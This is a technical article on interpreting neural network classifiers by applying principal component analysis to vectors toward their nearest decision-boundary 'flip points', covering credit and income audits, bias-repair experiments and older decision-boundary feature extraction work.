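# Ranking a neural network's input features by principal component analysis of the vectors to its nearest decision flips

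## Flip points and principal component analysis

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks. For each applicant, a computer can find, at least approximately, the smallest change in the data that would alter the network's decision. These changes may have something in common across thousands of applicants. To look for such patterns, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), two computer scientists at the University of Maryland, proposed in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* that the changes be stacked in a table and analyzed with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which data vary most. They read the output as a guide to which features most influence the network. A feature is one of the numbers that describe an input, such as an applicant's age or outstanding balance.

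In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) worked through an example using credit records released by the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), a credit-scoring company. The records cover 10,459 people, each labeled a "Good" or "Bad" risk. A small network with 20 input features classified 72.9 percent of the held-out people correctly. It classified the first person in the file as "Bad". The nearest input at which the scores for "Bad" and "Good" tie differs from that person's record in five features and is almost unchanged in the other fifteen.

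| Feature | Person's value | Nearest tie, fractions allowed | Nearest tie, counts kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average months accounts have been on file | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Satisfactory credit accounts | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last delinquency | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in last 12 months | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Revolving balance, percent of limit | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

A loan officer would expect the longer credit history and lower balance. The delinquency row is odd because it moves towards a *more* recent missed payment, which nobody would recommend. The table describes one network near one person's record, and its changes are made together. No single feature could flip this person's result by itself, and only 29 of the 190 possible pairs of features could.

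### From a decision to a flip vector

A classifier maps an input x, written as a list of numbers, to a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Classification networks usually end with softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes, the scores z₁(x) and z₂(x) then sum to one, so the network predicts class 1 wherever z₁(x) is above one half.

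The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two scores are equal. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call any point on it a flip point. The closest flip point to x, written x̂ below, solves an optimization problem:

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = z₂(x̂).

The double bars denote distance. In their experiments, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. That sum is meaningful only after someone chooses a scale for each feature, because there is no natural way to convert between units such as months and percentage points.

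For a network with continuous scores, no input in the other class is the nearest to a given input x, because another always lies closer. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary make this objection to earlier work on "counterfactual" explanations, which looked for the nearest differently labelled point. The boundary does have a point nearest to x, and occasionally several. For example, if the boundary is a circle centred on x, every point on it is equally near. The smallest distance is then still a single number, but which of the nearest points is found depends on the solver. The solver may also find a flip point that is only locally the nearest, since the problem is not convex.

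Subtracting the input from its closest flip point gives the flip vector, d = x̂ − x, with one entry per feature. For the person in the table, with fractions allowed, the five large entries are 21.6, 4.1, −1.4, 0.7 and −13.6 in the original units. Each row of the flip matrix F is one flip vector, so F = B − D, where D is the table of inputs and B is the table of their closest flip points. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's procedure builds one flip matrix from the correctly classified inputs and another from the misclassified ones. An analyst can also restrict a flip matrix to one kind of flip, such as "Bad" to "Good".

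Flip points for real data often have to meet extra conditions. A pixel's brightness must stay within its range, and a person can have only one marital status at a time. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of requiring counts to be whole numbers. A constrained flip point adds a stricter condition, that only a chosen set of features may change. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used constrained flip points to test the single features and the pairs.

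With more than two classes, each input has a closest flip point for every class other than the one the network assigns it, so a network with ten classes gives nine per input. If the network assigns x to class i, the closest flip point towards class j is the point x̂ that minimises the same distance, subject to z_i(x̂) = z_j(x̂) and both scores exceeding all others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary show a handwritten 8 that their network misclassified as a 3 with a softmax score of 98 percent. The nearest boundary, with class 8, was 0.16 away. The next nearest, with class 5, was 0.56 away, and the furthest, with class 4, was 2.16 away.

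Statements of this problem differ slightly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) requires only that no other score be *greater* than the two tied ones. This wording is safer because the strict version excludes points where three classes tie. If the nearest candidate is such a point, there may be no nearest point among those that remain.

### Principal component analysis

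Principal component analysis is applied here to the n rows of the flip matrix, the vectors d₁ to dₙ. For a unit vector a, the product a·dᵢ measures how far dᵢ extends in the direction of a. The average of (a·dᵢ)² over all n vectors measures how much of the collection lies along a. The first principal component is the direction a that makes this average as large as possible.

In matrix form, the number is aᵀMa, where M = FᵀF/n is the second-moment matrix. Each diagonal entry of M is the average squared change in one feature. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the changes in two features. It is large and positive when the two tend to rise or fall together on the way to the boundary, and large and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

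Maximising aᵀMa while keeping a at length one leads, by the method of Lagrange multipliers, to the equation

Ma = λa.

A vector a that satisfies Ma = λa is an eigenvector of M, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying a by M only rescales it, by the factor λ. Because a has unit length, multiplying both sides by aᵀ gives aᵀMa = λ. The eigenvalue is therefore the quantity to be maximised, and the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second component maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as features. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the vectors, and dividing an eigenvalue by that total gives its component's share.

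Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the standard version, which first subtracts the average vector from every row. M then becomes the covariance matrix, the eigenvalues are variances, and the share is a share of variance. For flip vectors, the centred and uncentred versions can give different components, because centring removes the average change, which is a large part of what one might want to know.

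The coefficients of a component are its loadings, one for each feature. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Component Analysis*, give an example with five indicators measured in 149 countries and put on a common scale. The first component accounts for 47.0 percent of the variance, and its loadings are 0.563 on healthy life expectancy, 0.538 on social support, 0.498 on freedom to make life choices, −0.381 on perceived corruption and −0.004 on generosity. Ranking the features by the absolute size of their loadings puts life expectancy first and generosity last. But generosity has by far the largest loading, 0.799, on the second component, which accounts for another 24.5 percent of the variance, so a ranking from the first component alone would miss its importance there.

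Statisticians often interpret a component as a whole instead of sorting its loadings. Jolliffe and Cadima, for example, analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounts for 78.8 percent of the variance and all its loadings have the same sign, so they call it "overall size". The second contrasts the three length measurements with the six height and width measurements, and they call it an aspect of shape.

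Yousefzadeh and O'Leary take the sorting approach. They look at the first component of a flip matrix and report the features with the largest positive and the largest negative coefficients. Merging the two lists by absolute value gives a single ranking. (They also use pivoted QR, a matrix factorization that orders features by how much each adds to those already chosen.)

### Why flip vectors carry information about features

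The geometry of the closest point connects the size of a change in a feature with that feature's influence. Let g(x) = z₁(x) − z₂(x) be the difference between the scores, so that the boundary is the set where g is zero. The gradient ∇g is the vector of rates at which g changes as each feature increases with the others held fixed. Since g does not change along the boundary, the gradient at any boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the boundary normal.

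A flip vector must be parallel to the gradient. If it had a component along the boundary, moving the flip point slightly along the boundary, against that component, would bring it nearer to the input, so the original flip point would not have been the closest.

The algebra is equally short. Minimise half the squared distance, which has the same solution as minimising the distance, and attach the condition g(x̂) = 0 with a multiplier μ:

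½‖x̂ − x‖² + μ g(x̂).

Setting the derivative with respect to x̂ to zero gives

x̂ − x = −μ ∇g(x̂).

Each entry of the flip vector is therefore proportional to the sensitivity of the score difference to that feature at the flip point, with the same constant for every feature. If g is twice as sensitive to feature 1 as to feature 2 there, feature 1 changes by twice as much. This proportionality is the mathematical basis for any claim that flip vectors show which features matter.

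The condition holds only if g is smooth, distance is Euclidean in the units in which the vector is written, the gradient is not zero at the flip point, and no other constraint is active there. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary mention a case with a zero gradient, in which z₁ falls to exactly one half and rises again without crossing it, but they reasonably set it aside as extremely unlikely. Additional constraints are far more common. In the FICO table, requiring whole-number counts increases the change in revolving balance from 13.6 to 24.5 points, while the change in satisfactory accounts stays almost the same, going from 4.1 to 4. The proportions in the right-hand column are therefore no longer determined by the gradient. The same can happen in a problem with several classes if a third class ties at the solution.

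For a linear score the result is much stronger. Let g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The boundary is then a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the gradient is w everywhere. The closest flip point must have the form x + tw for some number t. Putting this into g = 0 gives g(x) + t|w|² = 0, so t = −g(x)/|w|², and the flip vector is

d = −g(x) w / |w|².

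The vector depends on the input only through the number g(x), which sets its length and which way it points along the line. Every row of the flip matrix is therefore a multiple of w. If at least one input lies off the boundary, the matrix has rank one, and its first principal component is w/|w| or −w/|w|, with a share of 100 percent.

Take g = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, so that w = (2, −1) and |w|² = 5, with three inputs.

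| Input | g | Closest flip point | Flip vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| (0, 4) | −5 | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |
| (3, 0) | 5 | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |

The input (3, 0) lies on the other side of the boundary from (0, 0) and (0, 4), so its flip vector points the opposite way, but all three flip vectors lie on one line. The second-moment matrix has 2.72 and 0.68 on its diagonal and −1.36 off it, so its eigenvalues are 3.4 and 0. The eigenvector for 3.4 is (0.89, −0.45), or equally (−0.89, 0.45), since a vector and its negative mark the same line. Feature 1 ranks first because its loading is twice the size of feature 2's, the same ratio as their weights in the formula. Subtracting the average flip vector first would not change the answer here, because the average lies on the same line.

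For a linear model, the method recovers the order of the weights exactly. This is reassuring but has little practical use, because anyone with a linear model can read the weights directly. The method is meant for neural networks, whose weights don't show a feature's influence so simply.

### Curved boundaries

On a curved boundary, each flip vector is still parallel to the gradient at its own flip point, but the gradient's direction varies along the boundary, so the flip matrix no longer has rank one. Its first component is a compromise among these local directions, and longer flip vectors influence it more because principal component analysis squares their lengths.

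When the decision boundary is a circle, the ranking can depend on the choice of inputs. The formula g = x₁² + x₂² − 1 treats the two features identically. For the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 3), the closest flip points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the flip vectors are (−1, 0) and (0, −2). Without centring, the first component is (0, 1), with a share of 80 percent, which gives all the weight to feature 2 and none to feature 1. Replacing the inputs with (3, 0) and (0, 2) reverses the ranking, although the classifier is unchanged. With the linear formula, the inputs could change the lengths of the flip vectors but not the order of the features.

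*Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods* (Yousefzadeh, 2019), a doctoral dissertation, examined how far a 12-layer network departed from the linear case. The network separated photographs of ships from photographs of airplanes using 200 numbers per image. Along the straight lines plotted between flip points, the two scores moved away from one half, whereas they would have stayed there if the boundary were flat. The gradient at the input was also a poor guide to the flip vector. The angle between them tended to be wider for images further from the boundary, whereas for a linear score it would be zero at any distance. Estimates of the distance to the boundary based on the gradient and score at the input were too small, by a factor of about two for images very close to the boundary and twenty or more for some that were further away.

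In the same experiment, Yousefzadeh followed the gradient direction from each image until it met the boundary, and the distance along that path averaged only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. (For 7 percent of the images, the path left the range of valid pictures before reaching the boundary.) So a change in a noticeably different direction can flip the decision and be almost as small as the smallest change that does. In this network, the distance to the boundary is fairly stable, but the direction of the flip vector looks less stable, and the loadings depend on that direction. These figures come from a single network with two classes and may not carry over to credit data, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating the linear case as typical.

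There are two ways to read the components of a flip matrix. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary hold that the analysis identifies the most influential directions "and thus the most influential features", so a large loading marks a feature with a large influence on the network's decisions. They claim again in *Deep learning interpretation* (2020) that closest flip points reveal the most influential features. The older, more cautious reading is that a component describes only a joint direction of change, and no single loading measures the influence of its feature. Disputes arise when the boundary is curved, but the choice of reading hardly matters with a linear score and features on comparable scales, because there is only one direction and its coefficients are the model's weights.

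## The case that leading components show which features drive the model

Nothing guarantees that the first component ranks the features correctly when the boundary is curved, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's case does not depend on it. They start from how an analyst obtains flip vectors. In 2019, one of the best-known ways to explain a single decision of a neural network was LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. LIME randomly alters an input many times, records how the network classifies each altered copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients serve as measures of each feature's importance.

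In their 2020 paper, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary object that such coefficients describe the fitted formula, which may behave differently from the network. They cite work in which LIME's explanation contradicted the network's output. Lists of if-then rules that imitate a network have the same weakness. One such list gave different outputs from its network on more than 10 percent of the data, even though the data had only seven features. A flip point doesn't rely on an imitation of the network, so anyone can check one by feeding it to the network and seeing whether the scores tie. Checking that no nearer flip point exists is much harder.

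This is an advantage over LIME, but applying principal component analysis gives up part of it. When flip vectors point in many directions, the first component replaces them with one straight line, which simplifies the network much as LIME's formula does. The component's share of the variation would show how much this leaves out, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not report it. They do plot the flip vectors from the FICO credit data on the first two components, where the vectors form two cones pointing in exactly opposite directions, one for each kind of flip. A linear score would produce two opposite rays, so one direction seems to summarise that network fairly well. However, the plot leaves out the other 18 components, and the cones may be wider than they look.

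Flip vectors also let features change together, whereas testing one feature at a time can miss a feature's influence. The best example in the 2020 paper comes from the Adult Income data, a standard set of census records labeled by whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One record is for a 25-year-old Black man with an 11th-grade education who works as a machine operator. The network put him in the lower income class with a softmax score of 0.9989. Changing only his race moved the score by no more than 0.0007, so an auditor who ran only that test would conclude that race made no difference.

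Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then computed constrained flip points with his education held at 11th grade. To reach the boundary as a Black man, he had to be 41.9 years old and work 44.3 hours a week. As an Asian man, he had to be 32.4 and work 42.4 hours, with the same changes of job and marital status. When education could also change, the two ages were almost equal, at 30.3 and 29.9. So race affected this network's decision considerably when education stayed low, which testing race alone did not reveal. The example is a good argument for examining the boundary, although it involves one person and no principal components.

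A regulator or a bank's own auditors usually want to know how a network treats a whole group, such as women, immigrants, or everyone it turns down. Reading thousands of flip vectors one at a time is impractical, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary summarize them with principal components. If most people in a group cross the boundary in roughly the same direction, the first component captures that direction, and the features with the largest loadings are the ones that change most. The appealing intuition is that a feature that hardly changes on thousands of shortest routes to a different decision cannot matter much to those decisions. They give no further argument for the step from an influential direction to an influential feature, so support for it has to come from examples and experiments.

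### Auditing a group step by step

In 2020, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary presented the group audit as an eight-step procedure called Algorithm 2. The auditor starts with a trained model and a table D of inputs.

1. Apply pivoted QR to D to find features that largely duplicate others, and consider training a new model without them.
2. Compute the closest flip point of every input, or a constrained flip point.
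3. Form the flip matrix F, separately for correctly classified and misclassified inputs.
4. Apply pivoted QR to F to find the features with the most and the least influence on flips.
5. Check whether F is close to rank deficient, which would mean that the flip vectors occupy fewer dimensions than there are features. If so, look for features that never change and for features whose changes are combinations of others.
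6. Compute the principal components of F to find what the flip vectors have in common.
7. Count how often each feature differs between the inputs and their flip points.
8. Choose a yes-or-no feature that should not affect the outcome, switch it for everyone, and run the model again. Where the classification stays the same, the average change in distance to the boundary should be small. Where the classification changes, use pivoted QR or principal components to look for the reason.

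The FICO network in the previous section had 20 features because Yousefzadeh and O'Leary dropped three of the original 23 based on the first step. The seventh step can be informative without further mathematics. For example, in a network that predicts credit card defaults, they found that gender differed between input and flip point for only about 0.5 percent of the clients.

The procedure uses the word "influential" in connection with pivoted QR, and the counts are also meant to give insight into influence. The components are meant only to identify "commonalities among the directions". An auditor could therefore follow all eight steps while keeping to the cautious reading, that a component is only a joint direction of change. The stronger reading, that leading components show which features drive the model, comes from the 2019 paper and from how both papers describe their results.

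In step eight, the auditor changes a feature and watches what the model does, whereas the other steps draw conclusions from flip vectors the auditor has already computed. Step eight could therefore check what the loadings suggest, at least for yes-or-no features. For a feature like age, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe a similar check, in which the auditor computes constrained flip points with only age free to change and sees how much age has to change.

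### What the first components contained

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report first components for several groups of flips, including those of misclassified people. The table covers three groups whose flips go from the less favorable class to the more favorable one.

| Data and flip | Network | Test accuracy | Most positive loadings | Most negative loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, low to high income (2019) | 107 inputs, 12 hidden layers | 86.1% | Master's degree, capital gains, private-sector job | Preschool as highest education, unpaid work, capital losses |
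| Adult Income, people born in Mexico, low to high income (2020) | 88 inputs, 6 hidden layers | 86.08% | Higher education, capital gains, job in technology | Never married, female, capital losses |
| FICO, "Bad" to "Good" risk (2020) | 20 inputs, 5 hidden layers | 72.9% | Percent of accounts never delinquent, percent of accounts with a balance | Worst delinquency on record, months since last delinquency |

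The accuracy in the second row is for the whole test set, because Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give no separate figure for people born in Mexico.

Most of the income results match common sense. People with master's degrees and investments earn more, and a ranking that put such features at the bottom would be hard to believe. But this agreement is weak evidence about the network, because a table of average incomes by education would give a similar list.

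The entry for women born in Mexico is more useful because it describes something an auditor would want to know. A simple count is consistent with it. The closest flip point was male for 40 percent of the women in this group, while it was female for fewer than 1 percent of the men. A single flip vector would not reveal this pattern. This is probably the best example of what the group analysis can do, although the count and the component come from the same flip vectors, so any fault in those vectors would affect both.

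In the FICO row, the months since the last delinquency have a negative loading, so moving towards "Good" goes with a *more recent* missed payment. The same odd change appeared in the record of the first person in the file. The component thus extends a finding about one person to a group, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary hoped it would. It is harder to tell whether this network really rewards a recent missed payment, because the feature changes along with many others.

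Another data set, the Wisconsin breast cancer data, contains 30 image measurements for each of 569 breast masses, which are labeled benign or malignant. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network with 12 hidden layers on 80 percent of the masses. It classified all of those correctly and 94.7 percent of the rest, making about six mistakes. For flips from benign to malignant, the prominent features in the first component were the standard errors of radius and texture, which describe how much these measurements vary within one image. For flips from malignant to benign, they were the standard error of texture and the "worst area", a measure of the largest cell nuclei. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest that a clinician could use such a list to judge whether the network is sound, but they do not report that any clinician did.

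Neither paper gives the coefficients behind these lists, so it is hard to judge how much the listed features matter. The most negative loading in a component may still be close to zero. The loading for preschool is probably that small. A person can leave that category only by starting in it, and very few adults have no schooling beyond preschool, so the feature is unlikely to account for much of the movement in the whole data set.

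The choice of units also affects the ranking. In the 2019 income network, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary put numerical features on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave each category a value of 0 or 1. Switching job categories then adds as much distance as changing age by about 1.4 years, so flip points found on this scale will tend to change categories freely, whatever the network has learned. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call their scaling "suboptimal but illustrative" and say experts in the application should set the distance.

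The flip vectors themselves are also open to some doubt when the data contain many categories. In the dissertation, Yousefzadeh compared several solvers on 1,000 test records from Adult Income. The standard solvers did about as well as a specially designed algorithm on nearly 60 percent of the records. On most of the others, they stopped at flip points that were further away, sometimes several times further. An auditor using ordinary software could therefore get a noticeably different flip matrix for the same network.

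### Age in the credit-default data

The examples so far show what a component contains, but not whether it is right. A better test is to change what a network depends on and see whether the loadings change too. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did this with records of 30,000 credit card clients, labeled by whether they defaulted on the next payment. Their first network had five hidden layers and classified 81.8 percent of the test clients correctly. Age influenced its flips less than any other feature, and they found no significant difference between any client's age and the age at the closest flip point.

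Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then tried to plant a bias, using a design from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018). *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* had trained linear credit models on data with too few young people. About 52 percent of the clients were under 35, and removing 70 percent of these from the training set cut their share of it to about a quarter. A network trained on the remaining clients reached an accuracy of 80.83 percent on the original test set. Age was now its third most influential feature, and in the principal component analysis lower age counted against a prediction of "no default".

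To remove the bias, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary took the training clients labeled "default" whose closest flip point was older, and those labeled "no default" whose closest flip point was younger. They added these flip points to the training data, each with its client's label, and trained another network. Suppose a client of 30 defaulted and the closest flip point had an age of 40. The old network scored both labels equally at that point, and the new one was trained to label it "default". This tends to push the boundary further from the client in that direction. In the new network, age fell to 11th place and was no longer significant in the first component. Accuracy was 80.9 percent.

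The best evidence for Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's reading is that their analysis detected a planted bias. When they altered the training data in a way that singled out one feature, that feature moved from last place to third in the analysis. Separate work suggests that this kind of under-sampling can harm young people. Using different credit data, Ustun and colleagues measured how much people would have to change to win approval, on a scale based on population percentiles. The median for young adults was 0.66 under the model trained with too few of them and 0.14 under the ordinary model. Those models were linear, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about the neural network, but it does make it more plausible that there was a bias to find.

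It is less clear how much of this supports the *components*. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used pivoted QR to rank age last in the first network, and the ranks of third and 11th seem to come from pivoted QR too. For the components, they report only the direction of age's effect after the under-sampling and that age lost significance after the repair, and they give no coefficients. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that flip vectors respond to a planted bias than that the size of a loading measures that bias.

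It is also uncertain whether the new network relied more on age. If young clients were removed regardless of whether they had defaulted, the default rate at each age stayed roughly the same, and an ideal classifier would have had no reason to rely more on age. The removal left less data about young people, which may have made the network rely more on age, or may only have made its boundary less accurate where it had few examples. Relabeling some young clients as defaulters would have been a more reliable way to introduce a bias, because the network would have had to use age to fit the data.

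Yousefzadeh and O'Leary don't report two comparisons that would have helped. Removing the same number of clients at random would have shown how much age's rank moves when there is no bias to detect, and training each network several times from different starting points would have shown how much the rank moves by chance. They also don't report the constrained flip points for age that they recommend in their own paper.

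The repair is harder to interpret than the detection because it acts directly on the quantity used to judge its success. In *Debugging Trained Machine Learning Models Using Flip Points*, O'Leary and Yousefzadeh (2019) warn that added training points can have unintended consequences, and they advise checking the new network on all its features. They re-examined the influential features and the components, and concluded that only the treatment of age had changed. But the flip points they added were chosen because they involved a change in age, and the evidence of success was that flip vectors no longer involved much change in age.

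Suppose a network predicts "default" for a client unless age rises by 1 unit or the bill falls by 1.2 units. The closest flip point changes only age, so age is the only nonzero entry in the flip vector. Retraining then increases the required rise in age to 1.5 units and leaves the required fall in the bill at 1.2. The closest flip point now changes only the bill, and the entry for age is zero, even though raising age by 1.5 units would still flip the decision. If this happens for many clients, age can drop out of the first component while the network still uses it. The reverse can also happen, so a small shift of the boundary after the under-sampling could have moved age far up the ranking.

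The gain in accuracy from 80.83 to 80.9 percent is too small to settle the question. It would come to 21 people even if all 30,000 clients were in the test, and retraining alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The repaired network was also still less accurate than the original, which reached 81.8 percent. Accuracy for clients under 35 would have been more informative, because they were the ones the planted bias put at risk, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give only the overall figure.

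### Country of birth in the income data

The other retraining experiment started from a pattern already in the 2019 income network, where Mexico as country of origin had a large loading in the first component. People from Mexico were also more likely than people from any other country to have a closest flip point with a different country. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary took the people from Mexico whose closest flip point had a different country, 82 percent of whom had low incomes. For each person, they computed the closest flip point with the country fixed at Mexico. They added these points to the training data with each person's own label and trained a new network.

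Mexico did not appear in any of the first ten components of the new flip matrix. Accuracy on the 16,281 test records rose by 0.05 percent, or about eight records. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that they had changed the network's behavior towards people from Mexico, as they had intended.

The loading changed, but it is not clear that the network became fairer. For a low-income person from Mexico, the added point describes someone from Mexico with a better record, perhaps more education or longer hours, and labels that person as low-income too. According to O'Leary and Yousefzadeh, adding a flip point with the original label tends to push the boundary away from the original person. People from Mexico would then need a better record than before for the network to classify them as high earners. Points from high-income people push the other way, but points from low-income people outnumber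 them by more than four to one.

By this reasoning, changing country should have become an easier way to reach the high-income class, and the loading on Mexico should have grown, but it disappeared. Perhaps retraining altered the boundary in some other way, or the added points had a more complicated effect than this reasoning assumes. To reduce a gender bias, the workshop paper recommends adding flip points with a different gender, so that a network learns that gender alone should not change the answer. The equivalent here would have been to add points with a different country.

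Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not report the share of people from Mexico whom each network classed as high earners, so a reader cannot tell whether the new network treated these people better, worse or about the same. This is the weaker of the two retraining experiments as evidence that loadings track influence, because the loading moved in a direction that the method of repair does not readily explain.

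### Small networks and later work

All of these networks were fully connected and small even for 2019 and 2020. Going by the layer sizes Yousefzadeh and O'Leary list, the credit-default network had fewer than 800 weights and biases, and the larger of the income networks had about 57,000. Nobody appears to have repeated the age or Mexico experiment independently, at this size or larger, so the results rest on single runs by the people who proposed the method.

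Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, observe that many papers suggest pooling large numbers of individual explanations to describe a whole model, but few offer a method that is both reliable and fast enough to use. Their method searches for translations, or shifts that apply to many inputs at once. This suggests testing a first component by moving each person along it and counting how many decisions flip within a reasonable distance. If few did, the component would poorly describe how the group reaches the boundary, however sensible its loadings looked.

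Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, rank features without using components. They generate several altered inputs that a model classifies differently from the original and count how often each feature changes, which is close to the seventh step of Algorithm 2. In one experiment, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa. They took 200 accidents that the model classed as severe and generated ten altered versions of each. The driver's experience changed most often, in 34 percent of cases, followed by the cause of the accident at 33 percent and the type of junction at 29 percent. SHAP, a widely used measure of feature importance, ranked the same three features highest, but in a different order.

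Keshtmand and colleagues' results support Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's view that groups deserve separate attention. The feature that changed most often was inexperience for drivers with less than a year of experience, and junction type for those with more than ten years. But each comparison used only five accidents, so the rankings may not hold up in a larger sample.

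## The case that components describe directions and not single features

Every method described so far produces a ranked list of features. Older research applied almost the same algebra to decision boundaries without ranking features. In *Feature Extraction Based On Decision Boundaries*, Lee and Landgrebe (1993) asked how few numbers a classifier needs to make the same decisions it makes with all its inputs. They classified crops from light reflected off fields, using 60 brightness readings for each patch of ground, one per band of the spectrum.

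Each number Lee and Landgrebe were looking for could be a weighted combination of bands, and each combination is a direction in the space of inputs. They call such a direction a "feature vector", so when they write that a feature is informative, they mean that a direction is informative. A single band is the special case in which one weight is one and the rest are zero.

### Redundant and informative directions

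Each input is the sum of its components along any set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the input space. Lee and Landgrebe call a vector in such a set discriminantly redundant if deleting its component changes the class of no input, and discriminantly informative if doing so changes the class of at least one.

Their first theorem is that a direction parallel to the boundary at every boundary point is redundant. Suppose v is such a direction, but deleting the component along v moves some input x to a point in the other class. The line segment between the two points must then cross the boundary. But the segment runs along v, and a line in a direction that is parallel to the boundary everywhere cannot cross it. This contradiction proves the theorem. (The last step needs a smooth boundary. Such a boundary contains the whole line along v through each of its points, so any other line in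 that direction misses it.)

A direction v is uninformative if it is parallel to the boundary everywhere, meaning that v·N = 0 at every boundary point, where N is the boundary normal. A direction is informative if it is normal to the boundary at even one point, so it can qualify because of one input in a million. These definitions help decide which directions to discard, but not which of the remaining ones matters most.

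### The decision boundary feature matrix

To find all the redundant directions at once, Lee and Landgrebe average the products NNᵀ over the boundary S:

Σ = (1/K) ∫ N(x) N(x)ᵀ p(x) dx.

Here p(x) is the density of the data at x, and K is the integral of p over S, which makes the weights add up to one. Σ is called the decision boundary feature matrix. For any direction v, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·N)², so it is zero only if v is perpendicular to the normal N wherever the boundary passes through data. The rank of Σ, or its number of nonzero eigenvalues, is therefore the smallest number of directions that preserves every classification. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are one set of directions that does this.

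The eigenvectors are only one of many sets of vectors that span the same space. If a classifier depends on two directions, u and v, then u + v and u − v together carry exactly the same information, but with different coefficients on the features. The main argument for reading a flip matrix cautiously is that the theorem applies to the space the eigenvectors span together and gives no meaning for a single coefficient.

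A simulation in the same paper shows how misleading the coefficients can be. Two classes have the same average on each of three features. Every feature has a variance of 1 in both classes, except that features 1 and 2 have a variance of 3 in the first class. The boundary is a cylinder around the axis of feature 3, so it depends equally on features 1 and 2 and not at all on feature 3.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Loading on feature 1 | Loading on feature 2 | Loading on feature 3 | Accuracy with this and earlier components |
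|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 234.93 | 0.86 | −0.50 | 0.01 | 65.0% |
| Second | 171.49 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 70.0% |
| Third | 1.58 | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.98 | 70.0% |

The eigenvalues correctly show that two directions are enough. But ranking features by the first component would put feature 1 well ahead of feature 2, although the two are interchangeable by construction. The gap comes from random variation in the sample. With unlimited data, the two leading eigenvalues would be equal, and the choice of axes within their plane would be arbitrary.

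### Choosing the number of directions

Real boundaries are often curved, and the normals to a curved boundary usually span the whole input space, so the matrix has full rank and no direction is strictly redundant. Lee and Landgrebe therefore use only the effective decision boundary, the part that lies where most of the data are, such as the regions that hold 99.9 percent of each class. In practice, they remove outliers and pair each correctly classified training example with the nearest suitable example of the other class. They find where the straight line between the two crosses the boundary, compute the unit normal N there, and sum NNᵀ over all the pairs.

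The number of directions, which is supposed to be the reliable part of the older reading, also depends on judgment, because some eigenvalues are small but not zero and the analyst has to choose a cut-off. For winter wheat and other crops in Kansas, keeping enough eigenvalues to reach 95 percent of the total gave five directions, while keeping those above a tenth of the largest gave four. The choice hardly mattered there, since a single direction classified 93.4 percent of the test samples correctly and the full set 95.4 percent. In a four-class problem from South Dakota, the same rules gave three to six directions. Accuracy was 75.8 percent with three, 82.5 percent with six and 88.4 percent with all of them.

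An eigenvalue's share of the total also doesn't reliably indicate how much its direction contributes to accuracy. In the Kansas data, the first direction had 49.6 percent of the total and gave 98 percent of the full accuracy. In the South Dakota data, it had 61.5 percent of the total but gave only 70 percent of the full accuracy. A large share for the first component of a flip matrix would therefore be weak evidence that the component accounts for most of a network's decisions.

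### The neural-network version

In a longer report, *Feature Extraction and Classification Algorithms for High Dimensional Data* (1993), Lee and Landgrebe applied the method to neural networks. They defined the boundary just as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary later did, and estimated each normal by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the difference between the outputs changed.

One experiment divided wheat and other crops, recorded on two dates, into four classes. A network classified 94.4 percent of the test samples correctly using 17 features derived from the original 60 bands. Accuracy was 92.2 percent with three directions from the decision boundary feature matrix, 89.7 percent with three directions from discriminant analysis, which is based on differences between class averages, and 78.6 percent with ordinary principal component analysis of the readings.

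This is good evidence that the boundary contains directions worth keeping. It is less direct evidence about the original network, because Lee and Landgrebe trained a second network on the reduced inputs, and that network could have reached its accuracy in a different way.

They also tested how precisely one has to locate the boundary, this time with a classifier based on the density of nearby training examples. They varied the tolerance for boundary points from 0.01 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the features. With three directions, accuracy stayed at about 89 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for all 17 features. With only two, it fell as the tolerance grew. A group of directions can therefore remain useful despite errors that make the leading ones less reliable. This matters for flip points because ordinary solvers often stop at one that is not the closest.

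### How the flip matrix differs

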